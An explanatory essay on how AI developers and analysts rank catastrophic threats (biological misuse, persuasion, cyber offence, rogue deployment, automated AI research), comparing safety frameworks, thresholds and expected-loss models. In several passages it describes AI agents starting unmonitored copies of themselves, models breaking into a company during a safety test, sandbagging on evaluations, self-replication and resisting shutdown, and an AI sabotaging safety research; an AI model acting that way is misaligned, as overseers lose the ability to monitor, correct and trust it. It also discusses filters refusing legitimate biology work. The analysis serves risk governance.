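# Ranking catastrophic AI misuse threats and judging which are imminent

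## Which AI threats are being ranked, and why rank them?

Ranking AI threats means deciding which disasters that AI might cause, or help someone cause, should get attention first. AI companies do this when they choose what to test a new model for, and governments do it when they fund research and write rules. Some of the ranking is public, because most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tracks and what it will do about them.

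Public lists of AI threats are similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists six, including cyber misuse, autonomous systems and human influence. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that every major effort he knew of kept to roughly four domains: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, persuasion, and AI acting on its own.

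Sources agree much less on how bad a catastrophe has to be. OpenAI's definition includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) requires something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political order worldwide. The two death thresholds differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

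### The four groups of threats

**Biological misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to make or spread a disease. In Karnofsky's scenario, the person attempting this has a college education, some money and some time, but no relevant experience. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and few of those would want to. An AI model that could advise as well as a human expert, answering questions and looking at photographs throughout the work, would remove much of the protection this scarcity provides. Using COVID-19 as a guide, Karnofsky estimates that the damage could reach trillions of dollars.

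**Mass persuasion** is the use of AI to change the beliefs or actions of very many people, including by manipulation. A campaign could replace its television advertisements with millions of private conversations, each tailored to one voter, and win votes at a small fraction of the usual cost. If AI companies forbid political uses of their models, the advantage goes to whoever is willing to break the rules. Karnofsky admits that he cannot put a price on a manipulated election, which makes this group of threats hard to compare with a pandemic.

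**Rogue deployment** means an AI system running without the oversight its developer intended, whether on the developer's computers or elsewhere. For example, a company might use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to work on its software. One agent could start copies of itself where the company's monitoring does not cover them, and the copies could keep working without anyone knowing they exist.

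No person in that story meant any harm, so it is not misuse, but a person could also cause a rogue deployment deliberately. Buck Shlegeris, who introduced the term in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, allows that the AI itself, an employee or an outside hacker might cause one. Some later definitions are narrower. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running "without human knowledge or permission", which would leave out one that an employee starts on purpose.

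Rogue deployment belongs on the same list as misuse because the two overlap and compete for the same testers and computing power. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs it without its safety measures has both misused the model and started a rogue deployment. The two threats also often involve the same dangerous skills. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting autonomously, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. A criminal would want the same skills those models used.

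**Capability-driven risks** grow when a general AI ability improves, regardless of who uses it. Hacking and AI research are two such abilities. If AI models find serious flaws in common software faster than anyone can repair them, everyone who runs that software is in more danger, and at first it matters little whether the finder is a criminal, a spy agency or a stray AI agent. For AI research, Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top teams had a few hundred people each, and that a model able to do their work could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then be too fast for the people whose job is to check it.

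These groups overlap. Better models also make the biological threat worse, and most cyberattacks are misuse. The fourth group is separate because the same improvement in hacking or research increases several dangers at once and helps defenders.

### Threat models, uplift, thresholds and safeguards

A worry such as "terrorists might use AI" becomes a threat model when someone states the causal path from an AI capability, through an actor and a set of steps, to a specific harm. Chin describes the biological case as a hazard (a model with the relevant abilities), an event (the release of a biological agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death), then fills in the steps between. People can then check each step separately and look for the easiest one to block. Chin dislikes the term "threat model" because it implies a human attacker, and some AI risks have none. In rogue deployment, for example,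 the actor may be the AI itself.

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than with the other tools available. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on the risk a model adds beyond the tools the actor already has. The model may add risk by helping the actor work faster, at larger scale, more reliably, more covertly or with less expertise. A model that only repeats the contents of a textbook the actor already owns provides no uplift. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, judged that its Claude Fable 5 could provide a lot of uplift by giving a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

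How much uplift a model shows depends on the baseline. For its middle tier of biological and chemical risk, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The CSIS question points to what the actor has today, which includes capable open-weight models that anyone can download. The same model could therefore show large uplift on OpenAI's measure and very little on the other. Both choices are reasonable. A baseline that is updated as new tools become available measures what a company's own release would add, but it can also count each of a dozen successive releases as a small step without measuring their combined uplift.

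A capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's middle biological tier if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because its tests could not rule the ability out, without direct evidence that the model had it. News that a model "reached" a threshold therefore may not mean that it has the ability.

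Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, protect the weights from theft, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic runs smaller AI systems called classifiers alongside the main model. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task or a harmful output, Opus 5, an older model with weaker biological abilities, answers the request instead.

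### Weak actors and strong actors

Shlegeris has also argued that "misuse" covers two different problems. In the first, AI gives destructive power to people who were previously weak. The standard example is a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that seriously tried to make biological weapons and failed, but might have succeeded with expert advice from an AI. This threatens catastrophe only where attackers have the advantage, because defenders can use the same AI. In the second, AI gives people who are already powerful far more control over everyone else. A head of government might use it to stage a coup from within and then surveil the whole population, and the chief executive of an AI company might try something similar.

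These threats call for different remedies. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens gives some protection against a cult, but little against a president or chief executive who is entitled to give the model orders. For that threat, Shlegeris suggests transparency, which would make a small conspiracy harder to hide, and security against insiders. The remedies overlap somewhat, because a model that refuses to help with a coup would force the plotters to find a version that doesn't refuse, and a company can restrict access to that version.

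Not every threat falls neatly on one side of the line, because the same pathogen can fit different threat models depending on who uses it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, notes in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that states have probably built, or would build, most of the worst biological weapons. Releasing a model openly looks reckless if the concern is a terrorist. Ngo suggests that the conclusion might flip if the concern is a state, since the state will have its AI in any case and open models could help everyone else with defence.

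The public lists tend to focus more on weak actors than on powerful ones. OpenAI's four categories don't include a government or company using AI to seize power, though election interference comes close, so ranking those categories would leave that threat out however serious it is. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak lists concentration of power separately from misuse and loss of control, and says that it particularly concerns him.

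### Why rank them at all?

One reason to rank threats is that testers lack the time and money to test every one thoroughly. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now got days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single connection that they shared with other testers and that cut them off at a usage cap. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortage of access, information and time, and warns that it weakens the tests and confidence in them. Good tests are also expensive. One firm that wanted to build a harder hacking test would have had to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. A realistic biological test would mean recruiting novices and watching them attempt long laboratory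 tasks with harmless substitutes.

Safeguards also cost money, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much. After the Hugging Face break-in, and with early evidence that its coming Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

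Safeguards also block useful work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

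In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models to research a laboratory method for removing human cells from patient samples. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and the biologist gave two open-weight models 85%, against 75% for Anthropic's older Opus 5. One of the open-weight answers cost five cents. The trial had only one question and one marker, so it doesn't settle which model is better at biology. But it shows how a filter can turn away a legitimate researcher who then gets a good answer cheaply from a model without one.

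Even a government with enough money to address every threat would have to choose among them, because some measures against one threat make another worse. Barak describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted parties may keep them from a would-be poisoner, but it also concentrates power in those parties. For hacking, he would put at least as much effort into getting AI to defenders as into keeping it from attackers. For biology, he sees refusals by AI models mainly as a way to gain time for better defences, such as early detection of viruses and rapid vaccines.

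Ranking matters less when one safeguard helps against several threats. Strong protection of model weights helps against biological misuse, state hacking and some rogue deployments, so a company can justify it without deciding which is worst.

### Three meanings of "priority"

People who say a threat should come first may mean that it has the worst possible outcome. OpenAI, for example, puts biological tests ahead of the others in its weapons category because biological threats have higher potential severity.

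They may instead mean that it will arrive soonest. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has sorted eight AI-assisted weapons technologies in this way. Bioweapons and cyberattacks are in its near-term class, autonomous drones in the intermediate one, and nanoweapons and advanced nuclear arms in the long-term one. Nothing in that order implies that a nanoweapon would do less damage than a cyberattack. (Soonness has its own complications, since an ability can exist for some time before anyone uses it to do harm.)

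Or they may mean that work done now would help most. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, which AI could quickly make much easier. Banks would notice the early cases and spend more on detection, probably using AI of their own, before the losses became enormous. Society can't learn from experience in the same way with an engineered pandemic, and reliable refusals or theft-proof weights may take years to prepare. By this standard, a distant threat can deserve this year's money ahead of a nearer one if its remedies take longer to develop. The ranking also depends on who is doing the work. AISI favours problems whose solutions a government-backed body is best placed to deliver, so its ranking may not suit a company.

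Some of the evidence also mixes these meanings. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from a careers charity, cites a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much various scenarios concerned them. The spread of false information drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86%, and dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses from 73%. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether a scenario concerned people because it seemed disastrous, because it seemed likely, or both.

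## What tests decide whether a threat gets tracked?

Before developers rank threats, they decide which ones to track. If they track a threat, they test each major new model for the ability that would enable it, and prepare safeguards for when a model reaches a set level of that ability. They may still do some research on an untracked threat or cover it with an ordinary usage rule, but test results for it usually won't delay a release.

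The first companies to publish such lists explained little about how they chose the entries. Karnofsky pointed this out in December 2024 but didn't blame them, since thorough research could have taken years while AI kept improving. He proposed five criteria. OpenAI published five of its own in April 2025, the European Union published another set in July, and Anthropic explained its choices in February 2026.

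### Karnofsky's five criteria

Karnofsky first asks for a plausible threat model. An ability passes this test if giving many people access to a model that has it, without safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces. This excludes abilities that sound alarming but lead to no harm anyone can describe.

The threat must also be hard to guard against. If a quick, cheap measure would remove the risk, a company can adopt it as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible, without waiting for a threshold. Thresholds are for measures that are expensive or take long to prepare. Karnofsky gives three examples: refusals that users can't bypass, security that stops thieves who have help from insiders, and a sound plan for detecting and countering an AI that seeks power.

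The potential damage must also be very high, and must stay high after people react to the first incidents. Fraud fails this test because banks would respond before losses became enormous. In principle, Karnofsky would compare the damage that safeguards prevent with all their downsides, including the benefits of AI that people lose while they wait. Nobody can do that calculation with much confidence, so he uses fixed sums of money instead.

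He also wants a description precise enough to test. Testers could interpret phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from an early OpenAI policy, in too many ways. Karnofsky instead proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biology, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Because that is slow and expensive, a company would normally start with cheaper tests of skills that the hard task requires. A model that fails those would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, it might still be harmless in practice, but no feasible test could show that, so Karnofsky thinks the company should act as if the danger were real.

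Finally, the ability must be one that might emerge relatively soon, which keeps out speculation about machines with unlimited powers.

Six abilities passed the tests. For chemical and biological weapons, they are advising a non-expert and helping a moderately funded state programme. For hacking, they are helping a similar state programme and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating AI research. Karnofsky chose AI research partly to keep the list short. An AI that could do research in many fields might cause many kinds of harm, and tracking one well-chosen field can give warning of the rest.

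### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". In a footnote, OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed these criteria, but doesn't say which ones.

Three of the criteria resemble Karnofsky's. A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI (the most advanced models) to severe harm. It is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. It is severe if a plausible threat model involves enough damage to meet the company's threshold.

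A threat is "net new" if nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. Outcomes are the same only if they match in scale, cost and who is responsible. States have made biological weapons before, so the weapon isn't new, but a novice making one would be. Because the comparison excludes frontier AI, a threat doesn't drop off the list just because a rival's model gains the same ability.

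As with uplift, the result depends on the baseline. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the choice of baseline as an open question that companies might settle better by working together.

A harm meets the "instantaneous or irremediable" test if people feel it at once or if no feasible measure could put it right. An attack on a power grid qualifies because it does its damage immediately, even if engineers can restore the supply. Runaway progress in AI research might not hurt anyone at first, but OpenAI tracks it as "potentially irremediable". Slow harms that society can correct along the way do not qualify.

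OpenAI has no equivalent of Karnofsky's rule about safeguards, so it could track a threat that has an easy fix. Karnofsky doesn't require the harm to be sudden or permanent. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which is on Karnofsky's list, from its framework in the version that introduced the five criteria.

### The EU's characteristics and Anthropic's weighing

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, which is what GPAI stands for. It gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject. The severe risks it covers are "systemic" ones, and a systemic risk has three essential characteristics:

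- It comes specifically from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale through the value chain, from the model to the products and businesses that depend on it.

The Act defines the market condition broadly, to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

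Six further characteristics count towards calling a risk systemic, but none is required. The risk may grow as models become more capable or as more people use them. The harm may happen faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or be hard to reverse. Finally, a few people may be able to cause disproportionate harm. OpenAI requires a risk to be fast, irreversible or both, but here a slow, reversible harm could still qualify if it reached enough people.

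The code also names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Each company then compiles its own list of other candidate risks. The suggested examples include major accidents, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power, the last of which is missing from OpenAI's categories.

Anthropic weighs its criteria against one another instead of requiring a threat to pass each one. In an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company says it looks for high damage combined with high likelihood, and for a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or mild in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and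 whether warning signs would come too late to act on.

Anthropic combines damage with likelihood using expected damages, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A threat that kills nobody directly can therefore rank near the top if it makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose an AI that sabotages safety research raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3%. The extra percentage point adds half as much expected harm as the original 2%. Anthropic makes the same argument for prioritizing sabotage, using a 50% increase without giving a starting probability.

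Weighing is more flexible than a checklist, since great severity can make up for a low probability, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and at other times, by its own account, reasons informally.

### How much damage is enough?

OpenAI has two thresholds for damage. The *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

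OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It deliberately set a high bar in that framework so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms through other safety work.

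Karnofsky looks for threats with a "nontrivial" chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, a "substantial" chance of causing more than $10 billion, or both. He gives no percentages, but if the chances were 1% and 10% respectively, the expected loss in each case would be at least $1 billion.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a threat counts. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a country's payment systems for weeks, costing $20 billion but killing no one. It would far exceed the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and would meet Karnofsky's lower figure if it were likely enough, but it would fall well short of the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. A hundred separate attacks costing $900 million each would cost $90 billion in total, but none would reach $1 billion as a single incident.

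Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, without a numerical threshold, and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, its reference point is consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. The EU's characteristics also include no number of deaths or euros. Omitting a figure avoids false precision about events that have never happened, but it makes it harder for a critic to prove that a company left out a threat it should have tracked.

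### What each list contains

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe outcome, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of them. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe.

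| Threat | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | EU code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and new kinds of weapon | Critical and tracked levels | Named risk |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Same group as biological and chemical | Same group as biological and chemical |
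| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold | Critical level | Named risk |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | Critical level | Named risk |
| Automated AI research | Tracked, as "AI self-improvement" | Threshold | Critical levels | Part of loss of control |
| AI acting against its developer's intentions | Several research categories | Threshold for AI in high-stakes settings | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Named risk, as loss of control |

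Biological weapons and automated AI research appear in every column. The most striking gap is that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this odd when discussing the company's August 2026 report. He understood the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice. Anthropic does study how attackers use its models, but as part of its ordinary safety work rather than its catastrophic-risk policy.

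Companies may list a threat without having a test for it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes manipulation because the law requires it, but in May 2026 OpenAI had set no levels for it and called its approach exploratory. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

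### Nuclear weapons and self-copying AI under OpenAI's tests

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research category. Research categories are for capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't meet the five criteria for tracking. OpenAI didn't publish a result for each criterion, but the reasons it gave make it fairly clear why nuclear weapons didn't qualify.

A nuclear explosion is severe and instantaneous, and a small group building a bomb with AI advice would be net new. The case for plausibility is weaker. Basic design information is public, but a builder also needs specialised equipment, a great deal of classified expertise, and fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. The threat fails the measurability test, since OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In biology, researchers can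 at least run tests with harmless substitutes.

OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and checks that they do. It repeated its reasoning in May 2026, when it grouped nuclear weapons with biological ones to meet its legal duties. The two higher levels it set for that group mention only biological and chemical threats.

Autonomous replication and adaptation failed the tests for a different reason. The term means that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked it as part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI then split up that category and kept tracking self-improvement, but stopped tracking replication because it judged that the threat models were not yet mature enough.

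A convincing threat model is hard to write because the definition covers only harm that the AI causes without using any ability that OpenAI already tracks. A self-copying AI that robbed banks by advanced hacking would come under cybersecurity, and one that helped to make a virus would come under biology. That leaves an AI that causes thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, by some other route.

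Anthropic had already downgraded replication in October 2024, from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Its first policy, in 2023, had set the trigger partly to have some threshold in place while the company learned more about the threats. The company later decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't call for those safeguards. Its current policy concentrates on the danger that an AI a company relies on heavily could sabotage the training of its successors, or the evidence about whether they are safe, which it could do without escaping.

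### Does "measurable" exclude threats for the wrong reason?

A severe danger can be hard to test for, so requiring tracked threats to be measurable could leave out some of the worst ones. When OpenAI adopted its criteria, thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

Some abilities are hard to test because they interfere with testing. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model's ability and tendency to behave differently on a safety test than in real use, for example by hiding a dangerous skill. A model that was very good at this could also pass the test for sandbagging. Sandbagging might therefore never meet OpenAI's criteria for a tracked threat, even though it would make every other test result less trustworthy.

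OpenAI's research categories exist for such cases. The company commits to developing threat models and better tests for them, and to publishing summaries where it can. Some planned responses would also affect ordinary testing. If sandbagging is a problem, OpenAI would look for a way to draw out the model's real ability, or else assume a cautious upper limit for its score. OpenAI might also require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) if a model could act alone over long periods and had reached the "High" level in any tracked category.

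Hard-to-test threats stay under consideration, but no threshold forces a decision about them. OpenAI describes its responses to them only as "potential". For replication, the only response it lists is to make it a tracked category, and it sets no date for doing so and no level of ability that would trigger it.

Protection against these threats also depends on other tests working well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category whose threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI set that threshold too high, or its hacking tests missed something, a misaligned model could go without those safeguards too. This is less of a concern for the Astra model, which OpenAI already suspected of reaching the higher "Critical" level.

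There is still a good argument for measurability. If nobody can test a threshold, the decision falls to whoever interprets it, and a company about to launch a product has reasons to interpret it in its own favor. Karnofsky wanted limit evals for much the same reason.

Anthropic's policy handles the problem differently, by putting the burden of proof on the developer. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under such a rule, difficulty in testing for a threat becomes a reason for caution, because the developer will struggle to make the case. One weakness, which Anthropic concedes, is that people disagree about what counts as a good case. Its current policy recommends such arguments to the whole industry but does not promise that Anthropic will meet that standard regardless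 of what its competitors do.

Anthropic has also kept a threshold for automated research that it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if progress normally multiplied effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. A strict measurability test might have removed it from the list.

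Google supplements formal tests of whether its models could speed up AI research with records of how much they help its own researchers. It treats these records as evidence because it doesn't expect any outside group to try harder than Google itself to speed up AI research. Google has these records only because it does AI research every day, and it has no comparable record of novices trying to make biological weapons.

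## Can such different harms be compared, and what do experts put first?

An epidemic kills people, a cyberattack mostly costs money, and a manipulated election does neither directly. Analysts usually rank such threats by converting each one into an expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

For harms that people cause, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success causes. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $150 million, so AI has added $50 million.

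AI can also raise the other numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between "efficacy uplift" (attacks succeed more often), "volume uplift" (attackers launch more of them) and "target uplift" (attackers can go after richer and better defended victims). A test that measures only whether a model can complete an attack mainly provides evidence about efficacy uplift.

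### How a small change can reverse the order

In an invented example, an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss, and a wave of cyberattacks has a 50% chance of causing an $8 billion loss. The pandemic ranks first because its expected loss is $5 billion a year, compared with $4 billion for the cyberattacks. The cyberattacks rank first if the analyst lowers the pandemic's probability below 0.08%. Halving it to 0.05%, for example, reduces the pandemic's expected loss to $2.5 billion.

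An analyst can't tell from history whether the yearly chance of such a pandemic is 0.1% or 0.05%, because a century without one is likely either way (about 90% and 95%, respectively). An estimated 50% yearly chance of a cyber loss is much easier to check, because an analyst could see from a decade of records whether it was badly wrong.

Expected loss also treats a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one as equal if probability times size is the same for both. A government might still put the pandemic first after the halving, because its budget could absorb a loss of $8 billion but not one of $5 trillion.

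### GovAI's method: from a test result to expected deaths

A test of an AI model might show that it helps more students complete a laboratory task. It won't show how many people could die as a result. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, tries to get from one to the other. He considers a single threat model, in which one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation behind them, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His estimate multiplies six factors:

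- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory
- what share of those could also overcome real-world obstacles, such as the risk of detection
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely a release is to become an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

Without further help from AI, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could make such a virus. Hardly any of them would want to, so he puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.15% a year and the expected deaths at 2,000 a year. (These figures come from 100,000 simulated runs with varying inputs, so they don't multiply out exactly.)

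He then supposes that a future AI passes two thresholds. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. In the second factor, the trial result directly raises the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%.

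Righetti also changes some numbers that the trial wouldn't measure. He assumes that the same AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs to 40%, and that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try once they knew their chances had improved. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people are in groups he thinks are less likely than PhDs to try. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, to 14,000. At $8.75 million a life, based on a US government figure, the additional deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year.

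In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise most when skill and motivation increase together. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rose, to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year, with no change in skill, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. A developer that tested only for skill could therefore greatly underestimate the risk if AI also made this kind of attack more attractive.

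Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range for expected deaths after both thresholds of 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was lower than his, at 8,000 deaths a year and a 0.6% chance of an epidemic. They had read his figures and reasoning first, which makes their rough agreement less impressive, and some reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap.

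The method is still useful because it shows what the reviewers disagree about. We have good data on how many people hold the relevant degrees and how many die in natural pandemics, but much less evidence on how many people would try to cause an epidemic or how likely a release is to spread. A real trial could replace the assumed 10-point gain with a measured one, but it would not reduce the uncertainty in those last two factors.

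### Comparing $100 billion with $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in expected losses from hacking. Righetti's figure for biology is $100 billion, which seems to put biology slightly ahead of hacking.

The two figures describe very different patterns of harm. About 73% of the cyber total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which are many small crimes spread across every year. Without them, the cyber figure falls to about $18 billion, which is still a yearly total rather than the cost of a single disaster. Righetti's figure reflects an epidemic in roughly one year out of 100.

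The cyber estimate also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, and their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. Righetti's estimate covers one kind of attacker and assumes that nobody has added safeguards.

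Better inputs would help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate how benchmark scores would change each factor, and a simulation then shows how their uncertainty affects the final figure. Anterola and colleagues haven't yet taken that last step for hacking. For biology, they considered the evidence too limited to give any total. They would also measure biological harm in casualties instead of dollars, to avoid defending a price for a life.

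### What resists pricing

Karnofsky could not put a price on a manipulated election, and better data on AI persuasion wouldn't solve the problem. Even if researchers established that a campaign had moved 200,000 votes and changed the winner, they would still have to put a price on the difference between the two governments, which voters disagree about, and on the loss of trust among people who learned of the manipulation.

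The expected cost of losing control over an AI is hard to estimate for other reasons. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate a success rate. Attempts are also hard to count, because thousands of copies of one model might all behave alike, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent attackers. The damage might include losing the ability to correct later errors, which has no obvious dollar value.

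For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. This could give useful warning, but it doesn't estimate harm, so it produces no figure to compare with the harm from a pandemic.

Chin compares catastrophic risks by seven features instead of a price. They include whether anyone intends the harm, whether a human or an AI causes it, and whether it follows a direct path or emerges from feedback between many systems. Chin describes chemical and biological attacks as intentional, with a direct path from the model to the harm. Multiplication suits this kind of case, but it works much less well for one such as mass unemployment leading to political breakdown, because each stage changes the next.

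These features are useful for choosing protections, though they don't produce a ranking. For example, checking customers' identities makes sense against deliberate misuse but does little about a harm that nobody intends.

### Absolute risk and the risk one developer adds

Even when the harm from two threats is given in dollars, their order depends on whether one counts all the harm or only the harm AI adds. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths a year come to about $17.5 billion at his value for a life. Cybercrime therefore ranks far higher on total harm, but biology ranks higher on the harm AI adds, at $100 billion against $68 billion, though the weaknesses of those estimates still apply.

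A single developer's share can be smaller still. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that together add $50 billion a year to expected losses. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals move to the other four and the losses hardly change. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the $50 billion.

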